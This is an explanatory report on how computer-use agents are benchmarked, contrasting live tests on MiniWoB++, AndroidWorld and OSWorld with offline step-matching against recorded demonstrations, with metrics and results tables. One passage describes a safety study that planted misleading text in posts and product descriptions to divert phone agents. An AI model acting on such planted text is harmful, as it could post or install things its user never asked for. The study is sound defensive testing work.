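# Online benchmarks for computer-use models (MiniWoB++, AndroidWorld, OSWorld) and how they differ from offline step-matching

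## What it means to test a model that operates a computer

A computer-use model is an AI model that operates ordinary software through the screen. A user writes an instruction, such as "create an event called Dentist on 20 October", and the model carries it out by clicking, typing and scrolling in the user's calendar app. Many papers call such a model, together with the program around it, a computer-use agent or a GUI (graphical user interface) agent.

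Researchers test computer-use models with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Offline evaluation, or step-matching, starts from a recording of a person doing the task. The tester shows the model the recorded screens one at a time and compares each action it proposes with the one the person took, without carrying out any of the proposed actions. In online evaluation, the model acts on a running phone, desktop or web page, and code then checks the result. The same behaviour can fail offline and pass online, so a reader can't interpret a score without knowing how the testers measured it.

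### The loop and its vocabulary

In a live attempt, the model repeats a short cycle, which *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. The model reads the screen, works out how to proceed, and performs an operation. It receives the screen as a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is the structured list of buttons, text fields and labels that an operating system provides to assistive software such as screen readers. The action is a short command. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the command is Python code, such as `click(300, 540)`, which clicks the mouse at that point on the screen. The software responds, and the model receives the new screen.

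*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) describes this cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the environment is in a state *s*ₜ. The model receives an observation *o*ₜ, which is the instruction plus whatever the screen shows, and issues an action *a*ₜ. A transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* maps the state and action to the next state *s*ₜ₊₁, which produces a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁. The loop ends when the model issues DONE, issues FAIL, which marks the task as impossible, or runs out of steps. A reward function then scores the attempt from 0 to 1.

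The state is everything in the environment that affects what happens next, visible or not, including the events already in the calendar, the half-filled form behind another window, and the device's clock. A screenshot shows only a small part of this state, which makes the environment partially observable. For example, a calendar open at October looks the same whether or not there is already a Dentist appointment in November.

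A trajectory is the sequence of screens and actions in one attempt. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) writes it as τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*_T, *a*_T), where *s*ₜ is the screenshot at step *t*. Xie and colleagues would call that screenshot an observation.

The harness, the program that shows the model the screen, carries out its actions and sets the limits, can greatly change a model's score. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, kept the model constant and varied only the parts around it, such as how the harness described the screen and summarised earlier actions. Performance ranged from 4.72% to 42.72%. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. XLANG Lab's official *OSWorld* site accordingly separates general models from models trained only for computer use, and both from "agentic frameworks", in which several models share the work (commonly, one plans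 and another finds where on the screen to click).

The harness also enforces the step budget, the largest number of actions allowed in one attempt. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 in their original experiments. The budget stops a stuck model from scrolling forever, but it also fails attempts that would have succeeded with more steps.

The checker is the code that inspects the environment after an attempt and determines whether the model completed the task. The seed is a number that fixes the task's random details. For example, one seed might produce a Dentist event on 20 October, and another a budget review on 3 November. Models given the same seed get the same task, and running several seeds makes it less likely that a model scores well only because it got an easy version. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a study of web agents, used five seeds for each task and at most 10 steps per attempt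 in its tests on small web pages.

### One calendar event, scored two ways

The calendar instruction resembles a task in *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs on an emulated Android phone. The model has 34 steps to create an event with a given date, hour, title, description and length. A simpler version with only a date and a title is enough to show how the scoring works.

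Suppose a person has recorded the task in a calendar app that opens on October. The person taps the 20th, taps a "+" button, picks "Event" from a short menu, types "Dentist" and taps "Save". The recording has five steps, each with a screenshot.

In the offline test the harness gives the model the instruction and the first screenshot, and compares the action it proposes with the recorded one. What counts as a match differs from study to study; in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), for instance, a click has to land inside the right element's box and typed text has to agree with the recording. Then the harness moves on to the second recorded screenshot, whatever the model proposed for the first. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) gives the procedure formally. At step *i* the model receives a history

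*h*ᵢ = (φ(*a*₀, *o*₀), …, φ(*a*ᵢ₋₁, *o*ᵢ₋₁)),

where the *a*'s and *o*'s are the actions and screens of the reference recording and φ trims them to what the model can take in. The model's own earlier choices appear nowhere in it. A model that proposed a wrong tap at step one will find, at step two, a history in which the right tap took place.

Suppose two models are tested on these five screens. On the first, Model A proposes tapping the "+" button, because it can set the date later in the new event's form. Model B misreads the grid and proposes tapping the 21st. On the other four screens, both models propose what the person did.

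| Recorded screen | Person's action | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of October | Tap 20 | Tap "+" (no match) | Tap 21 (no match) |
| 20 October | Tap "+" | Match | Match |
| Menu | Pick "Event" | Match | Match |
| Empty form | Type "Dentist" | Match | Match |
| Filled form | Tap "Save" | Match | Match |
| **Step accuracy** | | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Live result** | | Event on 20 October: pass | Event on 21 October: fail |

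Both models have a step accuracy of 80%, which is the share of steps at which the proposed action matches the recorded one. If the tester counts a task as complete only when every step matches, both models fail.

In an online test, model A taps "+", picks "Event", types the title, opens the date field, selects the 20th, confirms and saves. It takes seven actions where the person took five, but it still passes because the checker reads only the calendar's database, which now contains a Dentist event on 20 October. Unless model B notices and corrects its mistake, it saves the event under the wrong date, and the checker finds nothing on the 20th. The task success rate, the share of whole tasks completed, is then 100% for model A and 0% for model B.

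The recorded route also never opens the date picker. Model A needs to use it to succeed, but the offline test provides no evidence of whether it can.

Alternative routes through a task are common, at least on phones. Im and colleagues had annotators mark every action that would validly advance the task at each step of 508 mobile tasks, and found an average of 2.95 such actions per step. In their example of booking a flight, a user might tap a search button, type a destination into the search bar or choose a shortcut called "Explore Trips", but a recording contains only one of these actions.

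A model can even improve at matching recorded actions while getting worse at the task. *GUI-Libra* (2026) illustrates this with a single screen and three possible actions: the recorded one, a valid alternative, and a wrong one. In the calendar example, suppose a model taps the 20th (the recorded action) with probability 0.2, taps the "+" (a valid alternative) with probability 0.7, and does something useless with probability 0.1. After further training, these probabilities become 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The offline score has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, but the chance of a valid action has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. The numbers are invented, so they show only that the two measures can move in opposite directions, not how often they do in real models.

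### What a live test needs, and what it misses

Rawles and colleagues call online evaluation that rewards the outcome of a task "a gold standard", and it is hard to disagree if the question is only whether the task gets done. It is also laborious, because each AndroidWorld task needs code to set up the phone beforehand and clear it afterwards. Without this reset, a model could do nothing and still pass because a Dentist event was left in the calendar from the previous attempt. The checker also depends on where the app stores its data, which an update may change.

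For many everyday apps, nobody can write such a checker. *PersonalAlign* (2026), a study of agents that learn a user's habits, acknowledges that users' intentions can often be fulfilled in several valid ways and that online evaluation would suit them, but it tested mainly offline. Many of the apps refused to run on an emulator for privacy and security reasons, so live testing required physical phones. No Android interface could confirm that an attempt had satisfied the user, so a person would have had to inspect every run, and the results depended on the phone model and app version. Testing against a recording avoids these problems and gives repeatable results.

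A live verdict can also be wrong. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were mistaken. A checker can also pass an attempt that should fail. In the calendar task, one that checks only for the Dentist event will pass an attempt that also deleted another appointment. Even a correct verdict may be uninformative. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, objects that scoring the end state hides how and why an agent failed, although an agent that mistypes needs a different fix from one that misses its clicks. In the calendar task, model B, which was one square off, gets the same zero as a model that never found the "+" button.

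### Three live benchmarks

Three online benchmarks are common in this field. MiniWoB++ is a set of small synthetic web pages, each with a short task such as entering a date and pressing a submit button. Rawles and colleagues count 114 tasks in it, while Xie and colleagues count 125. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks across 20 apps on an emulated phone. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a virtual desktop running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, most evaluations use 361 of them because the other eight need Google Drive accounts. In all three benchmarks, the model's actions take effect, and the model may reach the goal by a route the designers didn't anticipate.

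### Who relies on the scores

Developers use these numbers to describe what they sell. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, mentions testing by Anthropic and OpenAI. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, calls it "the world's best computer use model", lists organising a calendar among the chores it can take over, and reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the benchmark. That score includes credit for partly completed tasks, so it is not the percentage of tasks the model finished. It also comes from what OpenAI calls the "offline set", which contains tasks that work without an internet connection. The evaluation is still online in this report's sense, because the model acts on a running machine.

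Companies adopting AI agents often rely on benchmark results, vendors' documentation and small pilots to judge the risks before a wider rollout, according to the news story *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, a trade article about an agent called Sai, takes Sai's 73% score to mean that roughly three-quarters of the defined tasks could run without human intervention, which leaves a company to pay for handling the remaining 27% as exceptions. To do that, the company would have to know which tasks failed. A benchmark has a checker that identifies them, but an office doesn't, so someone would have to look over all of the work to find the failures.

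Safety evaluators also need to know what a model can do unattended, because an agent that can complete long tasks alone can also do damage alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both gains in computer use and the risk evaluations that preceded release. Some safety tests use the benchmarks directly. Liu and colleagues built on AndroidWorld, choosing 58 tasks and planting misleading text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in a post or a product description. The planted text lowered agents' success rates by as much as 36.2%. The team also built a static set from 210 screenshots of commercial apps, which is quicker to run and covers software that would be awkward to test live. With a screenshot, though, a tester can record only whether the agent would be misled in its next tap. The tap has to take effect for the tester to see whether the agent would then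 post the comment or install the app, or notice the mistake and go back.

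## Scoring recorded demonstrations step by step

Most offline tests use one of four collections of recorded demonstrations. Mind2Web covers websites, while Android in the Wild, AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey cover Android devices. Each demonstration, which many papers call an episode, pairs an instruction with the screens a person saw and the action they took on each one.

### Making the recordings

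For *Mind2Web* (2023), Deng, Gu and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to think up tasks on 137 popular websites and carry them out. At each step, the worker selected an element on the page and chose whether to click it, type into it or pick an option from it. The recording tool saved the whole page at each step, including its code and network traffic. The researchers checked the results by hand, threw out 61 of the 2,411 demonstrations, and cut unnecessary steps from 187 of those they kept.

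*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains far more demonstrations, 715,142 episodes in total. Workers operated emulated phones with a mouse and keyboard, starting from a random screen, and were told to imagine that a friend had asked them to do the task. The episodes are less varied than this total suggests, because about 87% of them come from a part of the collection that covers Google's own apps and has only 306 different instructions.

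AndroidControl is smaller and more diverse. Twenty annotators spent a year recording its tasks on physical phones, in apps they chose (Li, Bishop and colleagues, *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, 2024). They typed a short description of each action before taking it, so every task has both a high-level instruction, such as "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am", and a low-level instruction for each step, such as "set the hours to 6". A model can be tested with the low-level instruction, where it only has to find the right control, or with just the high-level one, which is harder because it also has to work out what to do next.

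The longest demonstrations are in GUI-Odyssey, where each task crosses several apps, such as finding a recipe, saving it in a note-taking app and ordering the ingredients. Lu, Shao and colleagues (*GUI Odyssey*, 2024) recorded the episodes on emulated phones and tablets, then removed any whose actions did not complete the instruction. The table gives the size of their original release, and a later one has 8,334 episodes.

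| Collection | Demonstrations | Coverage | Average steps | Recorded on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 2,350 | 137 websites | 7.3 | Real websites |
| Android in the Wild | 715,142 | At least 357 apps and websites | 6.5 | Emulated phones |
| AndroidControl | 15,283 | 833 apps | 5.5 | Physical phones |
| GUI-Odyssey | 7,735 | 201 apps | 15.4 | Emulated phones and tablets |

Researchers use most of these recordings for training and hold back the rest for testing. AndroidControl, for instance, has separate test sets for familiar kinds of task, unseen tasks, unseen apps and unseen categories of app. It matters which set a score comes from. *AdaptAgent* (2024) found that Mind2Web's "cross-task" test set, which uses familiar websites, overlaps substantially with the training tasks, so scores on it may be inflated. Researchers also test on samples to save time, as *SE-GA* (2026) did with 500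 episodes drawn at random from GUI-Odyssey.

### What counts as the same action

Matching starts with the type of action, so a tap can match only another tap. The rules then differ in how they compare the details.

Clicks are the most common action, and there are several ways to compare them. Deng and colleagues check whether the model chose the same element as the person, or an equivalent one on the same page. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* introduces HyperTrack, a collection of recordings from Chinese Android apps. When models are trained on HyperTrack, a click counts as correct if it lands anywhere inside the box that annotators drew around the right element.

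Android in the Wild stores screenshots without the app's own list of elements, so Rawles and colleagues needed a looser rule. They accept a tap if it is within 14% of the screen from the recorded tap, or if both taps fall inside the same detected text or icon box after enlarging that box to 240% of its size.

In the calendar example, this rule could count a wrong tap as correct. A month grid has seven columns, so neighbouring dates are about 14.3% of the screen width apart if the grid fills the width of a phone, and less than 14% apart if there is a small margin on each side. Model B, which taps the 21st instead of the 20th, could then match the person on all five screens and pass offline, although it would put the event on the wrong day.

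For scrolling, the HyperTrack rules require the same direction. Rawles and colleagues require only the same axis, so scrolling up matches scrolling down.

Typed text has to agree exactly under the HyperTrack rules. Deng and colleagues also report a score that gives partial credit, called operation F1. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that appear in the recorded action, with recall *R*, the share of the recorded words that appear in the model's action:

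F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the person's action was TYPE "Dentist appointment" and the model outputs TYPE "Dentist", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The step still fails, because Deng and colleagues count a step as successful only when both the element and the operation are correct.

### From matched steps to a score

Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks, and task *j* has *T*ⱼ recorded steps. Let *m*ⱼᵢ be 1 if the model's action matches at step *i* of task *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. Step accuracy is the share of all steps that match:

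step accuracy = (Σⱼ Σᵢ *m*ⱼᵢ) / (Σⱼ *T*ⱼ)

Some researchers, including Deng and colleagues, instead calculate the share for each task and then average over tasks, so a three-step task counts as much as a twenty-step one.

Episode progress usually means how far the model gets before its first mismatch. If *k*ⱼ is the number of matching steps before that point, then:

episode progress = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (*k*ⱼ / *T*ⱼ)

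Offline task success counts only the tasks in which every step matches. The product below is 1 if all the steps match and 0 otherwise:

offline task success = (1/*N*) Σⱼ Πᵢ *m*ⱼᵢ

The same model can score very differently on these measures. Model A has a step accuracy of 80%, but its progress and task success are both zero because its one mismatch comes at the first step. If it had missed only the last step instead, its progress would be 80%.

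In the original Mind2Web experiments, now of historical interest only, the model with the highest step accuracy on familiar websites matched 52.0% of steps but completed only 5.2% of tasks. A smaller version matched 50.3% of steps but completed 7.1% of tasks, or about five more of the 252 tasks in the test set.

*PersonalAlign* offers a compromise between these measures. Its cumulative success rate gives steps less weight the later they come in the trajectory, on the reasoning that an early error, such as opening the wrong app, would do more damage in a live attempt.

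### The model always sees the person's screen

All of these measures share step-matching's central assumption that the model gets the person's screen and history at every step, regardless of what it proposed before.

Step matching therefore counts valid alternative routes as errors. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own benchmark. Rawles and colleagues give the example of Android, which has a back button in its navigation bar, while many apps have their own back arrow. The two usually do the same thing, but they are in different places on the screen, so tapping one does not match tapping the other.

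Rawles and colleagues tested how much this matters by having a person judge live attempts by one of their agents, using an average of 86.5 episodes from each of four test sets. The person judged more tasks complete than automatic matching did, and the researchers concluded that offline task success is a lower bound on the true rate. That may hold for their agent in Google's apps, but it isn't guaranteed in general, because a loose matching rule can also pass a task that the model would fail, as the calendar example shows.

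The offline test also can't measure whether a model recovers from mistakes. Suppose Model B taps the 21st. In a live attempt, the next screen would show 21 October, and the model might notice and go back. In the offline test, the next screen shows 20 October because that is what the person tapped, so the model has no error on screen to notice or undo.

The recordings also contain few mistakes to learn from. All four teams told their annotators to avoid unnecessary actions or removed such actions afterwards. Deng and colleagues cut some steps in which people closed pop-up windows, although a model on the real website would have to deal with those pop-ups.

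The model also never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, which in a live attempt carry forward and compound. If it taps the wrong place, the test marks that one step wrong and puts the model back on the right path. The same happens if it declares the task finished halfway through.

This reset helps a model that tends to get lost, but it can hurt one that plans well. Model A's plan was to set the date in the new event's form. At the second step, it is given the page for 20 October and a history containing a tap it didn't make. The history also usually omits the reasoning behind its plan. Some researchers have proposed "semi-online" metrics that put the model's own actions and reasoning into the history wherever they match the recording.

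### Why researchers still use recordings

Rawles and colleagues described their method as "cheaper and reproducible at the expense of accuracy". They had considered having people watch the agent work, but found that this takes constant attention and is prone to error. With a recording, a researcher can test a model without a phone, an account or a reset between attempts, and every model gets the same screens.

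Scoring recorded steps takes few resources, so researchers can run some experiments that would be very hard to run live. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning* measured how much a model's choice varies when it is shown the same screen repeatedly. The researchers sampled 512 responses to each of 3,438 recorded steps, or about 1.76 million responses per model in each setting. On a live phone, they would have had to return the app to the same state before each response.

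Recordings can also cover software that live benchmarks mostly avoid. In 2024, Li and colleagues noted that existing live environments each covered at most 20 apps or websites, apart from MiniWoB++, whose pages are synthetic. AndroidControl covers 833 apps, including Amazon, Spotify and Booking.com. Many of these apps need an account, and some won't run on an emulator, but an annotator with an ordinary phone can use them once and save the screens.

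Commercial apps are also hard to check automatically, because most keep their internal data hidden. Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidDaily*, tried to get around this by running 350 live tasks in 94 closed-source apps and having an AI model judge the screenshots. This makes live testing of commercial apps possible, but the judge agreed with human evaluators only 87.37% of the time. Sui and colleagues also point out that static tests don't give a good measure of how well a model recovers from errors or coordinates many steps.

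A recording doesn't change when the app does. This keeps scores comparable over the years, but the test gradually becomes less like the software people use. Rawles and colleagues tried to measure part of this effect by training on episodes from Android 10, 11 and 12 and testing on Android 13. Their best agent matched 73.1% of steps on the standard test set and 63.2% on Android 13.

### Allowing more than one route

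The most direct fix is to record several ways of doing each task. In MobiBench, annotators mark every valid action at each step. ElderBench, released in September 2026, goes further by using the model's choices to determine which recorded screen comes next.

For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China aged 59 to 84 about what they would like an agent to do on their phones. The interviews produced 249 usable tasks, many of them worded indirectly, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." The researchers tested 130 tasks live, in 15 apps, and the other 119 offline because these involved payments, private accounts or content that changes too often. The offline tasks use Alipay, WeChat, Gaode Map, Taobao and Ctrip.

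For each offline task, annotators recorded several valid demonstrations on physical phones. At every step they saved the screenshot, the app's list of interface elements and the action. The researchers then merged the demonstrations into a task graph, as follows:

1. They compared screens from different demonstrations, using features such as the app's name, distinctive text and the elements on the page.
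2. They merged equivalent screens into a single node.
3. They drew an arrow between two nodes wherever a person's action led from one screen to the other.
4. They marked the screens on which the task was complete as DONE.

During a test, the model starts at the first node. If its action matches an arrow leaving that node, the model follows the arrow and sees the next screen. A click may be up to 50 pixels from the recorded one, and typed text needs to match only approximately. To pass, the model has to reach a DONE node and declare that it has finished.

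If a second annotator in the calendar example had tapped "+" first and set the date in the form, the graph would contain both routes, and Model A would pass. Model B would still fail, because no arrow represents tapping the 21st. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, the calendar columns are about 150 pixels apart, so the 50-pixel tolerance is small enough that the two dates are not confused.

The graph removes part of the central assumption, since the model now sees the screens its own actions lead to. However, the graph contains only screens that annotators recorded, so a valid route that nobody recorded still counts as a failure, as does a mistake the model could have corrected. The method also takes more work than simpler offline tests, because each task needs several demonstrations and a careful merge.

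Zhan and colleagues tested nine models, with these success rates:

| Model | Live (130 tasks) | Task graph (119 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 68.5% | 20.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 53.1% | 10.1% |
| AutoGLM | 51.5% | 20.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 50.8% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 40.0% | 4.2% |
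| GLM-4.6V | 33.8% | 11.8% |

Every model did much worse on the task graphs, and the ranking also changed. UI-Venus-1.5 came sixth live but first offline. Zhan and colleagues think part of the explanation may be that even a graph with several routes rejects a lot of good work, but they warn that the two sets contain different tasks in different apps. Shopping and payment apps may be harder to operate.

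The live scores are also uncertain, because an AI model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, judged whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers compared its judgments with human ones only for AutoGLM, where the two agreed 93.08% of the time.

The wording of the instructions also lowered the scores. When the researchers rewrote 100 of them as clear commands, AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61.

### Where current models stand on AndroidControl

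AndroidControl is still used, and *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* pairs it with a live test. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* has the broadest recent comparison, which covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of them, UI-TARS-72B-SFT, was built specifically to operate interfaces. It matched 95.05% of steps when it had the low-level instructions and 79.37% when it had only the high-level one. The best general-purpose model matched 70.04% with only the high-level instruction.

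The gap of almost 16 points between the two tests is hard to interpret. An instruction such as "set the hours to 6" usually leaves only one sensible action, so most mismatches on the low-level test are probably real errors. On the high-level test, the model has only the overall goal, so it may choose a wrong action or a good one that the annotator didn't take, and both count as errors. A perfect model would therefore score below 100% on the high-level test, but AndroidControl can't show how far below because it has only one recorded route for each demonstration.

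Several models in this comparison scored lower when they wrote out their reasoning before acting. Reasoning made their choices more varied, which reduced the number of matches when they had one attempt at each step. With eight attempts, models that reasoned first were more likely to match at least once. Some of the drop may again come from valid actions that differ from the recorded one.

Scores from different papers also can't be compared directly. *ScaleTrack* (2025) lists UI-TARS-7B at 72.5% on the high-level test, while the newer comparison gives 77.99% for UI-TARS-7B-SFT. The newer figure leaves out the steps in which the person opened an app, so the two percentages cover different steps.

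Scores are far lower when the recordings come from people using their own phones. *PersonalAlign* tested six models, including GPT-5.1, against the recorded actions of real users in 130 everyday apps. Even with complete instructions, the models matched only 23.5% to 29.8% of steps. The researchers take this as a sign that agents need to improve at everyday tasks. But these users were following their own habits, which a model can't predict from the instruction alone. All six models also scored within about six points of each other, which could mean that the users' unpredictability limits the scores more than the models' abilities do.

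## Small synthetic web pages: MiniWoB++ with and without training on it

A recorded demonstration can't show what happens after a wrong click. The simplest way to find out is to let the model click on a small web page built for testing. Researchers have done this since 2017 with the MiniWoB benchmark and its extended version, MiniWoB++. Each task is a tiny page with an instruction at the top, such as "Click button ONE", and code in the page checks whether the model followed it.

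Published MiniWoB++ scores range from under 30% to over 98%. A higher score can come from training on the benchmark's tasks as well as from a better model. One small model scored 27.1% without such training and 71.5% with it.

### How a task page works

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced MiniWoB, along with a platform where agents do web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) expanded it into MiniWoB++. The added tasks were meant to be longer, with more varied wording and layouts that change between attempts. For example, one original task asks the agent to tick up to six checkboxes, while harder versions ask for as many as twelve or describe the boxes by synonyms. Each page is 160 pixels wide and 210 tall, a small fraction of a phone screen.

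The Farama Foundation's *Creating a Custom Environment*, a tutorial from the organisation that now maintains the software, contains the code for a complete task. It works like this:

1. The page picks a random number from 2 to 5, say 3, and displays the instruction "Click Hello 3 times, then click Submit."
2. It draws a "Hello" button, a counter and a "Submit" button.
3. Each click on "Hello" adds one to the counter.
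4. When the model clicks "Submit", the page compares the counter with the number it picked. The reward is 1 if they are equal and −1 if they aren't, and the attempt ends.

The checker is a few lines of JavaScript in the same page as the buttons, so it needs no database or human judge. The model's actions also have lasting effects. It can't lower the counter after clicking "Hello" a fourth time, or go back after clicking "Submit" too early.

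Liu and colleagues saw this failure in an agent they trained to imitate demonstrations and then to improve by trial and error. It often pressed "Submit" before ticking all the boxes, and it never completed the twelve-box task. They thought a likely cause was that every demonstration contains a click on "Submit", while the boxes differ between demonstrations. When they instead used the demonstrations only to narrow down which kinds of action the agent tried, it completed the task 84% of the time.

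In the "Hello" task, the seed determines the number of clicks. But a fixed seed doesn't always produce the same page. According to the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide, 25 of 128 environments can still vary because of animations, font differences, or state left over from the previous attempt.

The page also has a timer. In the original scoring, a positive reward shrinks as time passes, so if *T* is the time limit and *t* the time taken, a correct answer earns about

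reward = 1 − *t*/*T*

In the guide's example, a correct click after two seconds earns about 0.8, which implies a limit of ten seconds. That limit suits a small, fast program, but a large language model can spend ten seconds on a single decision. Some tasks also give credit for partly correct answers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward* page, most publications ignore both the timer and the partial credit, and count each attempt as a success or a failure.

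### A date picker and a budget of ten steps

Some tasks take more actions than their small pages suggest. In choose-date, for example, the model has to operate a pop-up calendar. One sample instruction on the Farama Foundation's *choose-date* page is "Select 03/05/2016 as the date and hit submit."

The calendar opens on December. To reach 5 March, a model that works by clicking has to open the calendar, click "Prev" nine times, click the 5 and click "Submit", which makes 12 actions. For month number *m*, the total is

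1 + (12 − *m*) + 1 + 1 = 15 − *m*

Some harnesses stop an attempt after ten steps. EvalScope's *MiniWoB*, a current guide to running the benchmark, uses this limit by default. Under that limit, a model that pages back one month at a time can finish only when the date is in May or later. Two of the five sample instructions, for 14 January and 5 March, would need 14 and 12 actions, so unless the model found a shortcut, it would fail them even if it made no mistakes.

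The task also has conventions that a model new to it has to guess. "03/05/2016" means 5 March here, but a British reader would take it as 3 May. Another sample instruction uses "05/17/2016", which shows that the month comes first, since 17 can't be a month. A model trained on other seeds will have learned the format, but one seeing the task for the first time may get only the ambiguous date.

### Four ways to get a score

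Researchers use at least four protocols, and all of them produce a "MiniWoB++ score".

| Protocol | What the model gets from the benchmark first | What the score mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | General skill with interfaces |
| Prompted with examples or retries | Worked examples in the prompt, or another try after a failure | General skill, plus adapting to the examples or the failure |
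| Fine-tuned, held-out goals | Training on the same tasks with different seeds | How well it has learned these kinds of task |
| Fine-tuned, held-out tasks | Training on other MiniWoB++ tasks | Transfer to unfamiliar tasks |

In the choose-date task, a zero-shot model has to work out the date format and how the calendar works, because the prompt has no worked example to show them. A model tested on held-out goals has practised with this calendar and only has to find a new date. A model tested on held-out tasks has practised with other controls, such as menus and checkboxes, but not with the calendar.

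Prompted agents sometimes get a lot of help from their designers. Synapse, a prompted agent from 2023, first rewrites a date instruction as a list of clicks that includes how many times to press "Prev". *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Synapse's designers used seven types of rewriting for different MiniWoB tasks. Synapse's average of 98.5% on 56 tasks therefore reflects its designers' knowledge of the benchmark as well as the language model's ability.

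Retries can raise a score even when the prompt contains no examples. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) describes an agent that needs no worked examples but can reflect on a failed attempt and try again. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

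With *p* = 0.6 and three attempts, this is 93.6%. The calculation assumes that the agent can tell when it has failed. On MiniWoB++ it can use the reward for this, but outside a benchmark there may be no such signal, and some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone by trying again.

### The same model before and after training

*SeeClick* and *ShowUI* show how much fine-tuning can help. Each paper introduces a screenshot-based model of the same name, and both report results on the same 35 tasks.

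*SeeClick* (2024) first trained a general vision-language model, Qwen-VL, to find buttons and other elements on screens. It then fine-tuned the model on about 2,800 successful MiniWoB attempts, roughly 50 per task, and tested it on 50 random seeds per task. The tasks were familiar from training, so this was a test on held-out goals. For comparison, the paper also fine-tuned Qwen-VL on the same attempts without the earlier training on screens.

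*ShowUI* (2024) starts from a smaller and newer model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and adds a zero-shot test.

| Model | Trained on the benchmark's tasks? | Score on 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ShowUI | No | 27.1% |
| ShowUI | Yes | 71.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B (the basis of ShowUI) | Yes | 66.8% |
| SeeClick | Yes | 67.0% |
| Qwen-VL (the basis of SeeClick) | Yes | 48.4% |

Fine-tuning on the benchmark raised ShowUI's score by 44.4 points, to 71.5%. Most of that score was available without ShowUI's design, since the general training on screens that distinguishes it from Qwen2-VL-2B added only 4.7 points once both models were fine-tuned. SeeClick's general training added more, 18.6 points, to an older and weaker starting model.

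*ShowUI* also compares this result with Mind2Web, the collection of recorded website demonstrations. The zero-shot version did about as well as a fine-tuned SeeClick on two of Mind2Web's three test sets, but far worse than even the fine-tuned Qwen-VL on MiniWoB++. The paper attributes this to ShowUI's training on recordings, which seldom show what to do after an error, a situation that arises constantly on a live page.

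That is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. MiniWoB++ pages don't look much like real websites, and some tasks have unusual rules, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar pages. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, but testing the model on MiniWoB++ pages while correcting its course after every error would help.

### New seeds or new tasks

The largest effort to train on MiniWoB++ came early. For *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues paid 77 people to record over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks, which took about 6,300 hours. The original MiniWoB study had used only 17 hours of demonstrations, and an agent trained on them by imitation alone solved just 5% more tasks than random behaviour. The new agent learned from far more data, through trial and error as well as imitation, and matched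 the average human score.

The agent had trained on all 104 tasks, so its "human-level" result measures how well it learned them and gives little evidence of how it would handle a new one. Furuta and colleagues list a human average of 93.5% on 56 tasks, so matching people doesn't require a perfect score. According to Humphreys and colleagues, some tasks take practice or specialised knowledge such as terminal commands, and others have slightly ambiguous instructions or are sensitive to lag.

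In a more recent study, *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of generalisation. They trained a smaller "student" model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate successful attempts by a large "teacher", Llama 3.3 70B. They then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the student acts on the live pages and receives a reward when it succeeds. The main text mentions 30 tasks, but the appendix lists 99 for training and 23 for testing.

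| Model | Held-out goals | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Student, no training on the benchmark | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Student, reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Student, imitation only | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Student, imitation then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% |
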